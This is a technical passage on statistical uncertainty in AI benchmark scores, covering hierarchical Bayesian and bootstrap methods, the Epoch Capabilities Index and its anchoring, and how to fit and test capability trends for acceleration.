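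Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the framework in three case studies. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two areas. A simple average of the two area scores would also weight the areas equally, but its standard error would describe only those two areas. The hierarchical interval is meant to cover areas of this kind in general.

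The next study compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items each. With this much data, the choice of method made little difference, and both the hierarchical model and ordinary t-tests found that GPT-4o was better on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, a reading test.

The third study used the agent benchmark GAIA, with four models, 165 tasks and about ten attempts per task. Models mostly passed a task every time or failed it every time, and the beta-binomial model predicted the results better than the binomial one. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. The effect estimates are better evidence for this than the paper's formal comparison with a "null" model. The null model leaves out reasoning effort, but it is also binomial, so either difference could explain its poorer fit.

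*Benchmarks as Random Variables* supports the beta-binomial approach with results from the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and the agent benchmark Toolathlon. The beta-binomial extension fitted the data much better than a standard item response model. It left the ranking of agents almost unchanged (rank correlation at least 0.995), but showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty.

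HiBayES, by Luettgau and colleagues, includes an unsafe rule that treats two models as equivalent if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. In the pooling example, A's interval of 65% to 73% lies inside B's interval of 55% to 74%, but the 95% interval for A's lead runs from −6 to 14 points. That is too wide to call the models equivalent, and B needs more testing. The proper comparison is to subtract one model's score from the other's in each posterior sample and look at the distribution of the differences.

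### How much do the priors matter?

Critics of Bayesian methods object that the choice of prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that analysts state their priors openly, so others can challenge them, and that analysts can check whether the priors are plausible by simulating data from them.

The check matters in their own first case study, where the prior for the spread between areas is a half-normal with scale 0.1. This prior gives a 95% probability that the spread is below 0.2 in log-odds, or about 5 points for scores near 50%, but the coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8 in log-odds. By a rough calculation, the prior holds the estimated spread to about 0.35, while the two scores alone would give about 1.3.

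This shifts the scores for coding and reasoning by less than a point, because thousands of answers outweigh the prior. But it would make the model far too confident when predicting performance in a third area, and it would pull the score for a new area with only 20 items much too strongly toward the average. A sensible check is to double and halve the scale of each prior and see whether the conclusion changes.

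### Is a bootstrap enough?

The main alternative is the bootstrap, which creates thousands of datasets by resampling the real one with replacement and measures how much the score varies between them. A cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups, such as all the questions about one passage. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples within the groups, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the more conservative of the two. For agents that operate ordinary software, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends resampling task scenarios first and then the runs within them, because resampling runs alone leaves out sampling error.

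A bootstrap is usually enough for the average score on one balanced benchmark with hundreds of independent items. It needs no priors, and *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that hierarchical models can be harder to compute and that their priors can be hard to choose. But like the normal approximation, the bootstrap works badly on very small tests and gives a perfect score an interval of zero width. It also cannot account for prompts or scaffolds that the evaluator never tried, which a hierarchical model can include through a prior.

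*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, compared simple confidence intervals, an item bootstrap, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and an agent benchmark. On the agent benchmark, estimates from the cluster bootstrap shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

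Stable estimates are not necessarily accurate. A method that always returned its prior mean would be perfectly stable, and the priors presumably account for some of the advantage. A better test is whether the estimates predict results the analyst did not use. Hardy and colleagues ran this test with four outside agent benchmarks. Rankings from their hierarchical model had an average Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the outside rankings, compared with 0.46 for rankings by average score. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically significant by itself. When they combined the data and allowed for differences between benchmarks and leaderboards, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.43.

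Computation is rarely an obstacle to fitting a hierarchical model to a single evaluation. Twenty models and 500 items produce 10,000 model-by-item effects, which current software can handle. A beta-binomial model replaces them all with φ. Fitting also costs little compared with running agent tasks, which can each use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Fitting a whole leaderboard is harder. *AI Cartography* describes fitting its full set of items as computationally infeasible, so it fits many random subsets and combines the results.

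### A single published score

Forecasters often have only a single score published by the developer, without item-level results, repeated runs or results from alternative prompts. They can still include that score in a hierarchical model as a noisy measurement of the true score, but they have to estimate the size of the noise from other studies.

Suppose an agent solves 62% of 500 tasks. The binomial variance formula gives the combined noise from the choice of tasks and run-to-run variation. The analyst can take estimates of the other noise from studies that repeated the measurement.

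| Source of noise | Standard deviation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Items and runs | 2.2 points | √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) |
| Prompt wording | About 1 point | Four MMLU prompts in Messing's data, whose range implies about 0.7 |
| Scaffold | About 3 points | Three scaffolds in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* |
| Total | 3.8 points | Square root of the sum of squares |

The 95% interval is then 54.5% to 69.5%, whereas items and runs alone would give 57.7% to 66.3%. For a multiple-choice test with 198 items and no scaffold, the same calculation would raise the standard error only from 3.4 to 3.6 points. The extra terms therefore matter most for agent benchmarks and for very large tests.

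Close to 0% or 100%, a normal error on the score would allow impossible values. It is safer to put the prompt and scaffold noise on the logit scale and let a binomial distribution supply the rest:

```
# One row per published score: c correct answers out of n.
sd_setup ~ LogNormal(log(0.13), 0.5)   # prompt and scaffold noise, in log-odds
e[row]   ~ Normal(0, sd_setup)
c        ~ Binomial(n, inverse_logit(true_logit[row] + e[row]))
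```

The value 0.13 is the combined prompt and scaffold noise of 3.2 points, converted to log-odds at a score of 62%. The prior puts 95% probability on a spread between about 0.05 and 0.35, or roughly 1 to 8 points at that score. The prior has to be informative because one score per model and benchmark gives almost no information about the spread. A half-normal prior with scale 1, which would be harmless for item difficulty, puts the median spread at about 16 points here and would make the published score nearly useless.

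Where several organisations have tested the same model on the same benchmark, analysts can use their scores to help estimate the spread. Anthropic's 65% and Epoch AI's 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond differ by 0.42 in log-odds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.30. This is near the upper end of the prior, as expected for a gap large enough to attract attention. Developers may also choose favourable settings, which analysts can allow for by giving e a positive mean for self-reported scores.

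Errors are partly correlated across models. If Wang's rule for pairs of models holds, models that take the same benchmark typically share about half of their item-and-run variance. The analyst can treat that half as one shift for the whole benchmark and the other half as separate noise for each model. A developer is also likely to test its models with the same prompt and scaffold, so part of the prompt and scaffold noise should be common to all of that developer's scores on the benchmark.

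## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale (from 2025)

A single benchmark cannot track capability over several years. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score so close to the maximum that further progress barely shows. Newer benchmarks are harder, but older models score near zero on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Evaluators also run different models on different benchmarks, so two models released years apart may have no test in common.

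### The Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale by treating each benchmark as if it were a single item with partial credit. Their equation is the S-shaped curve of an item response model:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

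Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 88% on the older one and 27% on the newer one. The logits of these scores are about 2 and −1, so the newer benchmark is 3 units harder. If model B was tested only on the newer benchmark and scored 50%, its capability is 1 unit above A's, and it should score about 95% on the older benchmark.

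Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with fewer than four scores. They found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, nor does doubling them all and halving every slope, so they fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. The root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual scores was about 10 percentage points.

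The error bars were only a rough guide. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability until the total squared error rose by 5%, and used the size of that move as the bar. This doesn't correspond to a stated confidence level. With 1,324 scores and 253 free parameters, standard least-squares theory implies that moving a capability by one standard error raises the total by about 0.1%, so a 5% rise corresponds to roughly seven standard errors. A model's bar also depends on data from other models. Doubling the number of other models would roughly double the total error and widen the bar by about 40%, even if the model's own scores stayed the same.

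The fit also gave every score the same weight, whether it came from 30 questions or 14,000. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily into two would double its influence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and changed the index's statistical method in autumn 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices that builds a similar scale, describes the ECI's intervals as bootstrap intervals, based on documentation consulted on 30 August 2026. Epoch AI's page for Alexander Barry lists a report on the new Bayesian method, by Emilia Álvarez and Barry, dated 4 November.

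The equation for the expected score is the same as before. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the rest of the model, which in pseudocode looks like this:

```
# Shared distributions
sd_slope     ~ LogNormal(log(0.5), 0.5)
median_noise ~ LogNormal(log(0.1), 0.5)
sd_noise     ~ LogNormal(log(0.5), 0.5)

# One value per AI model (m) or benchmark (b)
C[m]     ~ Uniform(-50, 50)
D[b]     ~ Uniform(-50, 50)                       # must sum to 0
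alpha[b] ~ LogNormal(0, sd_slope)                 # must multiply to 1
s[b]     ~ LogNormal(log(median_noise), sd_noise) # kept below 0.5

mu = inverse_logit(alpha[b] * (C[m] - D[b]))
k  = 1 / (4 * s[b]^2) - 1
score[m,b] ~ Beta(mu * k, (1 - mu) * k)
```

The last line is the Beta likelihood, which cannot produce scores below 0 or above 1. Its mean is the expected score μ, and its standard deviation is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), which equals s when μ is 0.5 and shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1. Because the distribution also excludes exactly 0 and 1, Epoch AI first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

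Each benchmark has its own noise level s, so scores on noisier benchmarks count for less. The noise has the same form as the sampling error of a test with 1/(4s²) independent right-or-wrong items. The prior for a typical benchmark's s is centred on 0.1, which corresponds to a test of 25 items, regardless of how many items the benchmark has. Sampling error alone on the 198 items of GPQA-Diamond would give an s of only 0.036.

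The slope also affects how precisely a score measures capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 5 percentage points in the score shifts the implied capability by 2.5 ECI points on WeirdML and by about 1 on ARC-AGI.

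Benchmark slopes and noise levels come from shared distributions, and this partial pooling stabilizes the estimates for benchmarks with few scores. Capabilities have flat priors and the fit uses no release dates, so a model with few scores isn't pulled toward its contemporaries and has a wide interval. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. On Zhu's scale, the median standard error falls from 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 for the most capable fifth, mainly because evaluators test leading models on more benchmarks.

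Zhu fitted the model by maximum likelihood, which finds the single best set of parameters. With this method, Zhu could not use a beta likelihood and had to use one noise level for all benchmarks. If a benchmark has its own noise level but only a few scores, a curve can pass almost exactly through all of them, so the estimated noise shrinks toward zero and the likelihood grows without limit. A Bayesian fit largely avoids this problem because it averages over all plausible parameter values, and the shared distribution ties the noise of a benchmark with few scores to that of the others.

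Epoch AI fits the statistical model in PyMC. Capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated in the posterior, so a short pilot run estimates these correlations and the main run uses them to sample from the posterior more efficiently. The published ECI is the posterior mean for each AI model, with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Epoch AI's earlier method gave OpenAI's o1-mini an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, a width of about four months of progress at the frontier's later pace.

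### Two models without error bars

Epoch AI fixes the origin and unit of the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every posterior sample and rescaling all other models to match. These two anchors get no error bars, and the interval for any other model shows how uncertain its place is on the scale that the anchors define.

The uncertainty about the anchors' true capabilities moves into the other models' intervals. Let t be a model's position between the anchors, so that t is 0 at an ECI of 130, 1 at 150 and 2 at 170. For small errors in the unscaled capabilities, expressed in ECI points:

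error in a model's ECI = its own error − (1 − t) × Sonnet's error − t × GPT-5's error

Suppose that each of the three errors is independent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Model's ECI | Standard deviation | Share of variance from the anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.8 points | 33% |
| 150 (not GPT-5) | 2.1 points | 50% |
| 160 | 2.8 points | 71% |
| 170 | 3.7 points | 83% |

The intervals widen above GPT-5 even though every model in the example is equally well measured. The models' errors are also strongly correlated. For two models near 170, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.1 points, because the anchors' errors cancel. An analyst who treated the two published intervals as independent would get 5.2 points and might wrongly conclude that the models cannot be told apart. In the real fit, errors in the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes add further correlations. The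 safe method is to subtract one model's ECI from the other's in each posterior sample, as for a single evaluation.

A mistake in the distance between the anchors stretches or compresses the whole scale. This changes a trend's slope in points per year but not the ratio between two slopes, so Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute slope values meaningless and only relative changes in slope informative. It also warns that a model's ECI can shift when new results for other models are added, because all the data are fitted together. A trend fitted to values downloaded at different times would therefore mix slightly different scales.

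### What the noise term contains

The noise in such an index is the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the score its overall capability predicts. Sampling error is usually a small part of this gap. Zhu fitted 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks and estimated that the gap has a standard deviation of 0.449 on the logit scale. At a score of 50%, this is about 11 percentage points, close to the 10 points Ho and colleagues found.

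For comparison, the sampling error of a 50% score on N items is 2/√N on the logit scale:

| Items | Sampling error (logits) | Share of the residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.365 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.200 | 20% |
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.142 | 10% |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.089 | 4% |
| 14,042 (MMLU) | 0.017 | 0.1% |

These figures include run-to-run variance for a single run. They probably overstate how much items and runs contribute, because by Wang's rule, models tested on the same benchmark share about half of this error. Shared error has the same effect as making the benchmark slightly easier or harder, so the estimated difficulty absorbs it. The earlier allowance of 0.13 logits for prompts and scaffolds would explain another 8% of the variance. For a benchmark the size of GPQA-Diamond, all these sources together account for less than a fifth of the variance.

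Differences between the organisations that report scores probably explain part of the rest. In Zhu's data, 23% of the scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, 34% from other leaderboards, 26% from the models' developers and 17% from unattributed sources. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, but only 19% on the others. If developers report favourable results, the error does not average out evenly over time. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick scores, and relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect.

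Another part is real specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models tended to do better.

To separate these two parts, an analyst could split the noise into two terms:

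logit of a score = α(C − D) + specialisation of the model on the benchmark + error in this particular score

Separating the last two terms, specialisation and error, takes repeated measurements, as with prompt effects. Zhu's data contain 357 combinations of model and benchmark with more than one published score. Specialisation cannot explain differences between scores for the same combination, so these differences could be used to estimate the error term. Zhu instead treats each score as a separate observation with the same kind of noise, which also makes estimates for models with many published scores on one benchmark look more precise than they are. The gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mentioned earlier, implied an error of 0.30 logits. If that were typical, differences between sources would make up about 45% of the residual variance, but that gap was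 probably unusually large.

The logit scale may inflate Zhu's estimate. A model with a predicted score of 2% can easily get nothing right on a short test. After Zhu changes the 0 to 0.001, the score is 3 logits below the prediction, almost seven times the estimated standard deviation. Zhu adjusted 89 scores of exactly 0 or 1. If 20 of them were this far from their predictions, they would account for about a fifth of the residual variance. Epoch AI's Beta likelihood handles such cases better because the same gap is only 2 percentage points on the original scale.

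Both models assume that the residuals are independent, but specialisation violates this assumption. An AI model that is unusually good at programming tends to beat its predicted score on every programming benchmark. If it has scores on six of them and their residuals have a correlation of 0.5, the survey formula for grouped items gives a variance 3.5 times as large as for independent results. The six benchmarks then provide about as much information on general capability as 1.7 independent ones, so the credible interval for the AI model's capability is too narrow.

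### Choosing and rescaling the scores

Many models have several scores on the same benchmark because evaluators tested them with different amounts of reasoning or through different hosting companies. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, the index keeps only the highest score on each benchmark to capture the upper end of a model's capabilities. It combines scores from different settings only for models with the same name and release date. Ho and colleagues also used the highest score.

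This rule removes some errors that only lower scores, such as answers cut off by a faulty host. It adds little bias when one setting is clearly better than the others, because that setting usually scores highest. When several settings are about equally good, the highest score is biased upward, as it is with prompts. The earlier bias of 3.2 percentage points for the best of five prompts on 200 items would correspond to about 0.6 ECI points with ARC-AGI's slope and 1.7 with WeirdML's.

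If every model had the same number of settings, the estimated difficulties would absorb most of this upward bias. But if newer or leading models have more settings, the trend becomes too steep, and the statistical model has no term to correct for the bias. Scores also look more consistent than they are, because the highest score from five equally good settings varies only about two-thirds as much as a single score. The best setting can also differ between benchmarks, and then the index describes a combination of settings that no user could run at once.

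Epoch AI also rescales some scores before the fit. It sets the score expected from guessing to 0%, so 25% on a four-option test becomes 0%. Where it knows a benchmark's error rate, it sets the highest achievable score to 100%. The old version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 had an error rate of 43%, so a score of 40% becomes about 70%. Rescaling the ceiling removes the false slowdown near it, but also multiplies the noise in the score, by 1.75 in this example. It also assumes that models get no credit on faulty items, which was not true of SWE-Bench Pro. If a model has scores on both the old and new versions of FrontierMath, Epoch AI uses only the new one, so the test isn't counted twice.

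### One capability or several?

An index that gives each model one capability has to treat every difference in models' relative strengths as noise. Suppose two models take two programming benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks, all equally difficult and with a slope of 1. The first model's capability is 0.5 logits above the benchmarks' difficulty in programming and 0.5 below it in mathematics, and the second model's is the reverse. Each scores 62% on two benchmarks and 38% on the other two. The index gives both models the same capability and predicts 50% on every benchmark, so its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. This is slightly more than Zhu's 0.449, but none of it is measurement error, so longer tests and repeated runs would not reduce it.

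The choice of benchmarks then affects the ranking. Adding a third programming benchmark to the four moves the first model ahead by about 0.2 logits.

How much this matters depends on how much models' strengths really differ. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham, in which two dimensions explained most of the variation in scores. The first was general capability, and the second separated out models that are strong at programming but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are.

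Zhu (2026) ran two tests in *One Capability or Many?* whose results seem to contradict each other. The data came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all models with the same evaluation software, so differences between sources are unlikely to explain the results. The data cover 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work.

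The first test was a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. A standard rule is to keep a dimension only if it explains more variance than the corresponding dimension in random data of the same size, and only one did. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

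In the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four work benchmarks, a model's average score explained 77% of the variance, while three factors explained 81%. This gain was small but statistically significant, and the gain on the other eight benchmarks was similar. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate on the work benchmarks.

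The two results are compatible. With only 96 configurations, a second dimension has to be fairly large to stand out from random data, but a smaller one can still improve predictions. One capability captures most of the differences between these models, and some of the remaining differences are real rather than noise.

Capability also looks more one-dimensional when models released at different times are compared, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. When Zhu removed the linear trend with release date from each benchmark, the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 points. A single scale may therefore suit a trend over several years better than a ranking of models released in the same month.

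The alternative is to give each model several capabilities and let each benchmark weight them differently:

logit of the expected score = sum over capabilities of (benchmark's weight × model's capability) − difficulty

An August 2026 Bayesian extension of the ECI estimates four capabilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agent tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a version that estimated only one. Part of that gain probably comes from including groups of people alongside the AI models. Most people find the puzzles easy and graduate science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern.

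The larger model also needs more data than are available. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated fits produced different sets of capabilities until the analysts added two assumptions. They assumed that expert groups are at least as good as less expert ones, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. The second assumption is a problem for measuring trends because it builds some of the progress into the estimates.

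A simpler option is to fit a separate scale to each group of related benchmarks. Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics, according to its *Overview*. In the example above, each version would fit the scores perfectly and show which model is better at which subject. But each version uses fewer benchmarks, so the remaining noise averages out less.

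## Fitting a capability trend to uncertain scores

A capability index gives each model a value and an error estimate. Forecasters plot the values against release dates, fit a line and extrapolate it, and most treat the values as exact. How much this harms the forecast depends on whether the errors are independent across models, and on whether the line is used to predict capability or to predict something else from capability.

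### A trend in three layers

A statistical model that takes the errors into account has three layers, which in pseudocode look like this:

```
# t = release date in years, x = published capability, se = its standard error
trend[m] = a + b * t[m]                      # the trend
C[m]     ~ Normal(trend[m], sd_process)      # process scatter
x[m]     ~ Normal(C[m], se[m])               # measurement error
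```

The slope b is the rate of progress. Better testing would bring the published value x closer to the true capability C, but it would not reduce the process scatter, because that scatter comes from real differences between models. An analyst who has the individual benchmark scores can replace the last line with the equations that link scores to capability, and estimate the capabilities and the trend together.

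If the errors are independent, with an average of zero, ignoring them does not bias the slope. An ordinary straight-line fit computes:

slope = sum of (t − t̄)x / sum of (t − t̄)²

Each error in this sum is multiplied by a number that depends only on release dates, so errors that average zero don't bias the slope, but they do make it less precise. If every value has the same standard error s, measurement error alone gives the slope a standard error of s / √(sum of (t − t̄)²).

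The ordinary fit also gives a poorly measured model as much influence as a well measured one. The three-layer model instead weights each AI model by 1 / (sd_process² + se²). Suppose two AI models have standard errors of 1 and 3 points. Without process scatter, the better measured one gets nine times the weight of the other. With process scatter of 3 points, it gets only 1.8 times the weight, because even a perfectly measured score can still fall several points from the trend.

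### Thirteen record-setting models

Epoch AI fits a line to reasoning models that had the highest ECI when they came out. The table uses Epoch's data from 1 September 2026. Each standard error is the width of the 90% interval divided by 3.29. The last column shows each model's distance from the fitted line.

| Model | Release | ECI | Standard error | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
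| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 0.9 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 1.0 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 0 (fixed) | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 1.1 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
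| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 1.6 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 1.8 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

The slope is 14.2 points a year. For these dates, √(sum of (t − t̄)²) is 1.84 years, so independent errors of about 1.5 points give the slope a standard error of about 0.8 points a year. The 95% interval is roughly 12.5 to 15.8, so the noise adds little uncertainty to the slope if the errors are independent.

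Weighting the models changes the fit little. With process scatter of 0.7 points, the weighted slope is 13.5. Leaving out process scatter would be a mistake because GPT-5, whose standard error is zero by definition, would then get infinite weight and force the line through its score of exactly 150.

The models' distances from the line have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, less than the roughly 1.4 that independent measurement errors alone should produce. This could be luck, since scatter this small would occur about a quarter of the time. It would also happen if the models shared much of their error, because shared errors can move or tilt the whole line without scattering models around it. The estimated process scatter is zero if the published errors are independent and about 0.7 points if only 0.9 points of each model's error is specific to that model.

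### Errors that many models share

Adding models reduces the effect of independent errors on the fitted slope, but not the effect of an error that grows steadily with release date. If score inflation grew by one point with each year of release date, the slope would be one point per year too high with either 13 models or 1,300. An error that is the same for every model, such as the common effect of a fixed prompt, doesn't change the slope.

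Any error in the distance between the two models that fix the ECI scale also affects the slope, though Epoch AI treats their positions as exact. Suppose that every model, including these two, has its own error of 0.9 points, which roughly reproduces how the published intervals widen above GPT-5. The 20-point distance between the fixed models then has a standard error of 1.3 points, or 6.4%, which adds an error of 0.9 points a year to the slope. The models' own errors contribute only 0.5. Together they give a standard error of 1.0 instead of 0.8, and adding more models would not reduce the 0.9 that comes from the scale.

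Other shared errors have no published size. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. If this has become more common, part of the 14 points does not reflect progress in general capability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind AI forecasts, found that repeated observations depend heavily on a few sources and that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale. A change at one of these sources can shift many models' values at once.

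An analyst can carry shared errors into the trend by fitting a separate line to each posterior sample or bootstrap refit of the index, which preserves the correlations between different models' errors. Epoch AI does this with 500 refits. The middle of the resulting band rises by 14.9 points a year, slightly faster than the central line, mainly because o1-mini's interval extends much further below its score than above it.

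### Fitting only the record-holders

Record-holders' values are too high on average, for the same reason as the best score from several prompts. A constant excess would not affect the slope, but the excess grows with the number of close competitors. In September 2024, only o1-mini and o1-preview were close to the top. By August 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were within 1.4 points of each other. If the models in each group were equally good and had independent errors of 1.5 points, the highest value would be on average 0.8 points too high in the group of two and 1.5 points too high in the group of four. The difference would add about 0.4 points a year to the slope.

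A record-only fit also leaves out the time since the last record. The last record in Epoch AI's fit is Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. No model in its data from the rest of the summer scored higher, so the best score on 1 September was still 162.5, while the line extended to that date had reached 165.2. Including the time without a new record would have made the fit less steep. A record-only fit also hides scatter because it excludes models that score below an earlier record, so the line looks more precise than it is.

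Analysts can check for these effects by fitting the trend to all the main releases from leading developers, whether or not they set records, or to the best value available on each day.

### The jump to 174

In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached an ECI of 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14.2 points a year, the five-point gain is about four months of progress.

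The difference between the two models is probably real. If each model's score has an independent standard error of 0.9 points, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even if each score's standard error were 1.5 points, the gap would be more than twice its own standard error.

Whether the trend has changed is a separate question. The line fitted to the 13 earlier models predicts 167.9 for Fable 5.2's release date. Treating those models' values as exact gives a 90% prediction interval of about 165.5 to 170.5, and less than a one in a thousand chance of a value as high as 174. Epoch AI's interval, which includes the uncertainty in the index, runs from 164.5 to 174.1 for 12 November. Under that interval, a value as high as 174 had about a one in twenty chance.

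Even a one-in-twenty chance makes the result seem more surprising than it was. GPT-6 Astra had also set a record since the fit, and the chance that at least one of two new record-holders lands in the top 5% is up to 10%. The frontier had fallen below the trend line during the summer, so part of the rise was catching up. The data also already included a six-point jump, from o1-mini to o1. Epoch AI's new fitting method may explain a little of the gap too.

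*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. A lucky error in Fable 5.2's value is a less likely explanation when a second model has also reached the top, but an error could still affect both. One possible source is benchmarks that the best models have nearly saturated. In a simplified model of the ECI in *a benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The newest models may therefore be the least precisely measured, and they also have the most influence on the slope because they are at the end of the line. Adding Fable 5.2 alone to the 13 models raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.6.

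The three-layer model can err in the opposite direction. With process scatter of 0.7 points and a measurement error of 2 points for Fable 5.2, it would estimate Fable 5.2's true capability at 168.6 and attribute nearly all of the jump to noise. A normal distribution this narrow gives real breakthroughs almost no probability. A Student-t distribution is a safer choice for process scatter because it allows occasional large departures from the trend. An analyst who wants to test for acceleration also has to fit a trend whose slope can change.

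### Has progress accelerated?

A change in slope takes time to detect because slopes over short periods are very imprecise. With r evenly spaced releases a year over T years, each with independent error s, the standard error of the slope is approximately:

SE = s × √(12 / (rT³))

Waiting twice as long makes the slope estimate almost three times as precise. The time needed to reach a given precision is proportional to s to the power two-thirds, so eight times as much noise requires waiting four times as long.

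The table applies this reasoning to the ECI and shows how long after a change in slope a test at the 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting the new slope. The calculations use the exact formula for small numbers of models and assume seven record-setting releases a year, an old slope of 14 points a year and a known date for the change.

| New slope | Errors of 1.5 points | Errors of 3 points |
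|---|---|---|
| 28 points a year | 5 months | 9 months |
| 21 points a year | 9 months | 18 months |
| 17.5 points a year | 18 months | Never |

The last entry is "never" because with errors of 3 points the old slope itself is too uncertain for the comparison.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect an acceleration in simulated data where capabilities suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. They fitted two connected lines to the frontier models, estimated the breakpoint from the data, and reported an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, close to the factor of four from the formula. The size of the acceleration made little difference to detection time, which Ho and colleagues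 found surprising. By the same formula, larger accelerations should be detected much sooner.

The procedure detected accelerations quickly, but it also produced many false positives. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. Because the breakpoint is not fixed in advance, the procedure will often find one where chance makes the later slope look steeper. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has accelerated, a reported acceleration raises that chance to only about 40%, even if the procedure never misses a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend the procedure as a prompt for further investigation.

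On the real data, the estimated breakpoint was in spring 2024. The slope after it was 1.95 times as steep as the slope before, just under the threshold of 2. On the ECI scale, the slopes before and after would be roughly 8 and 16 points a year.

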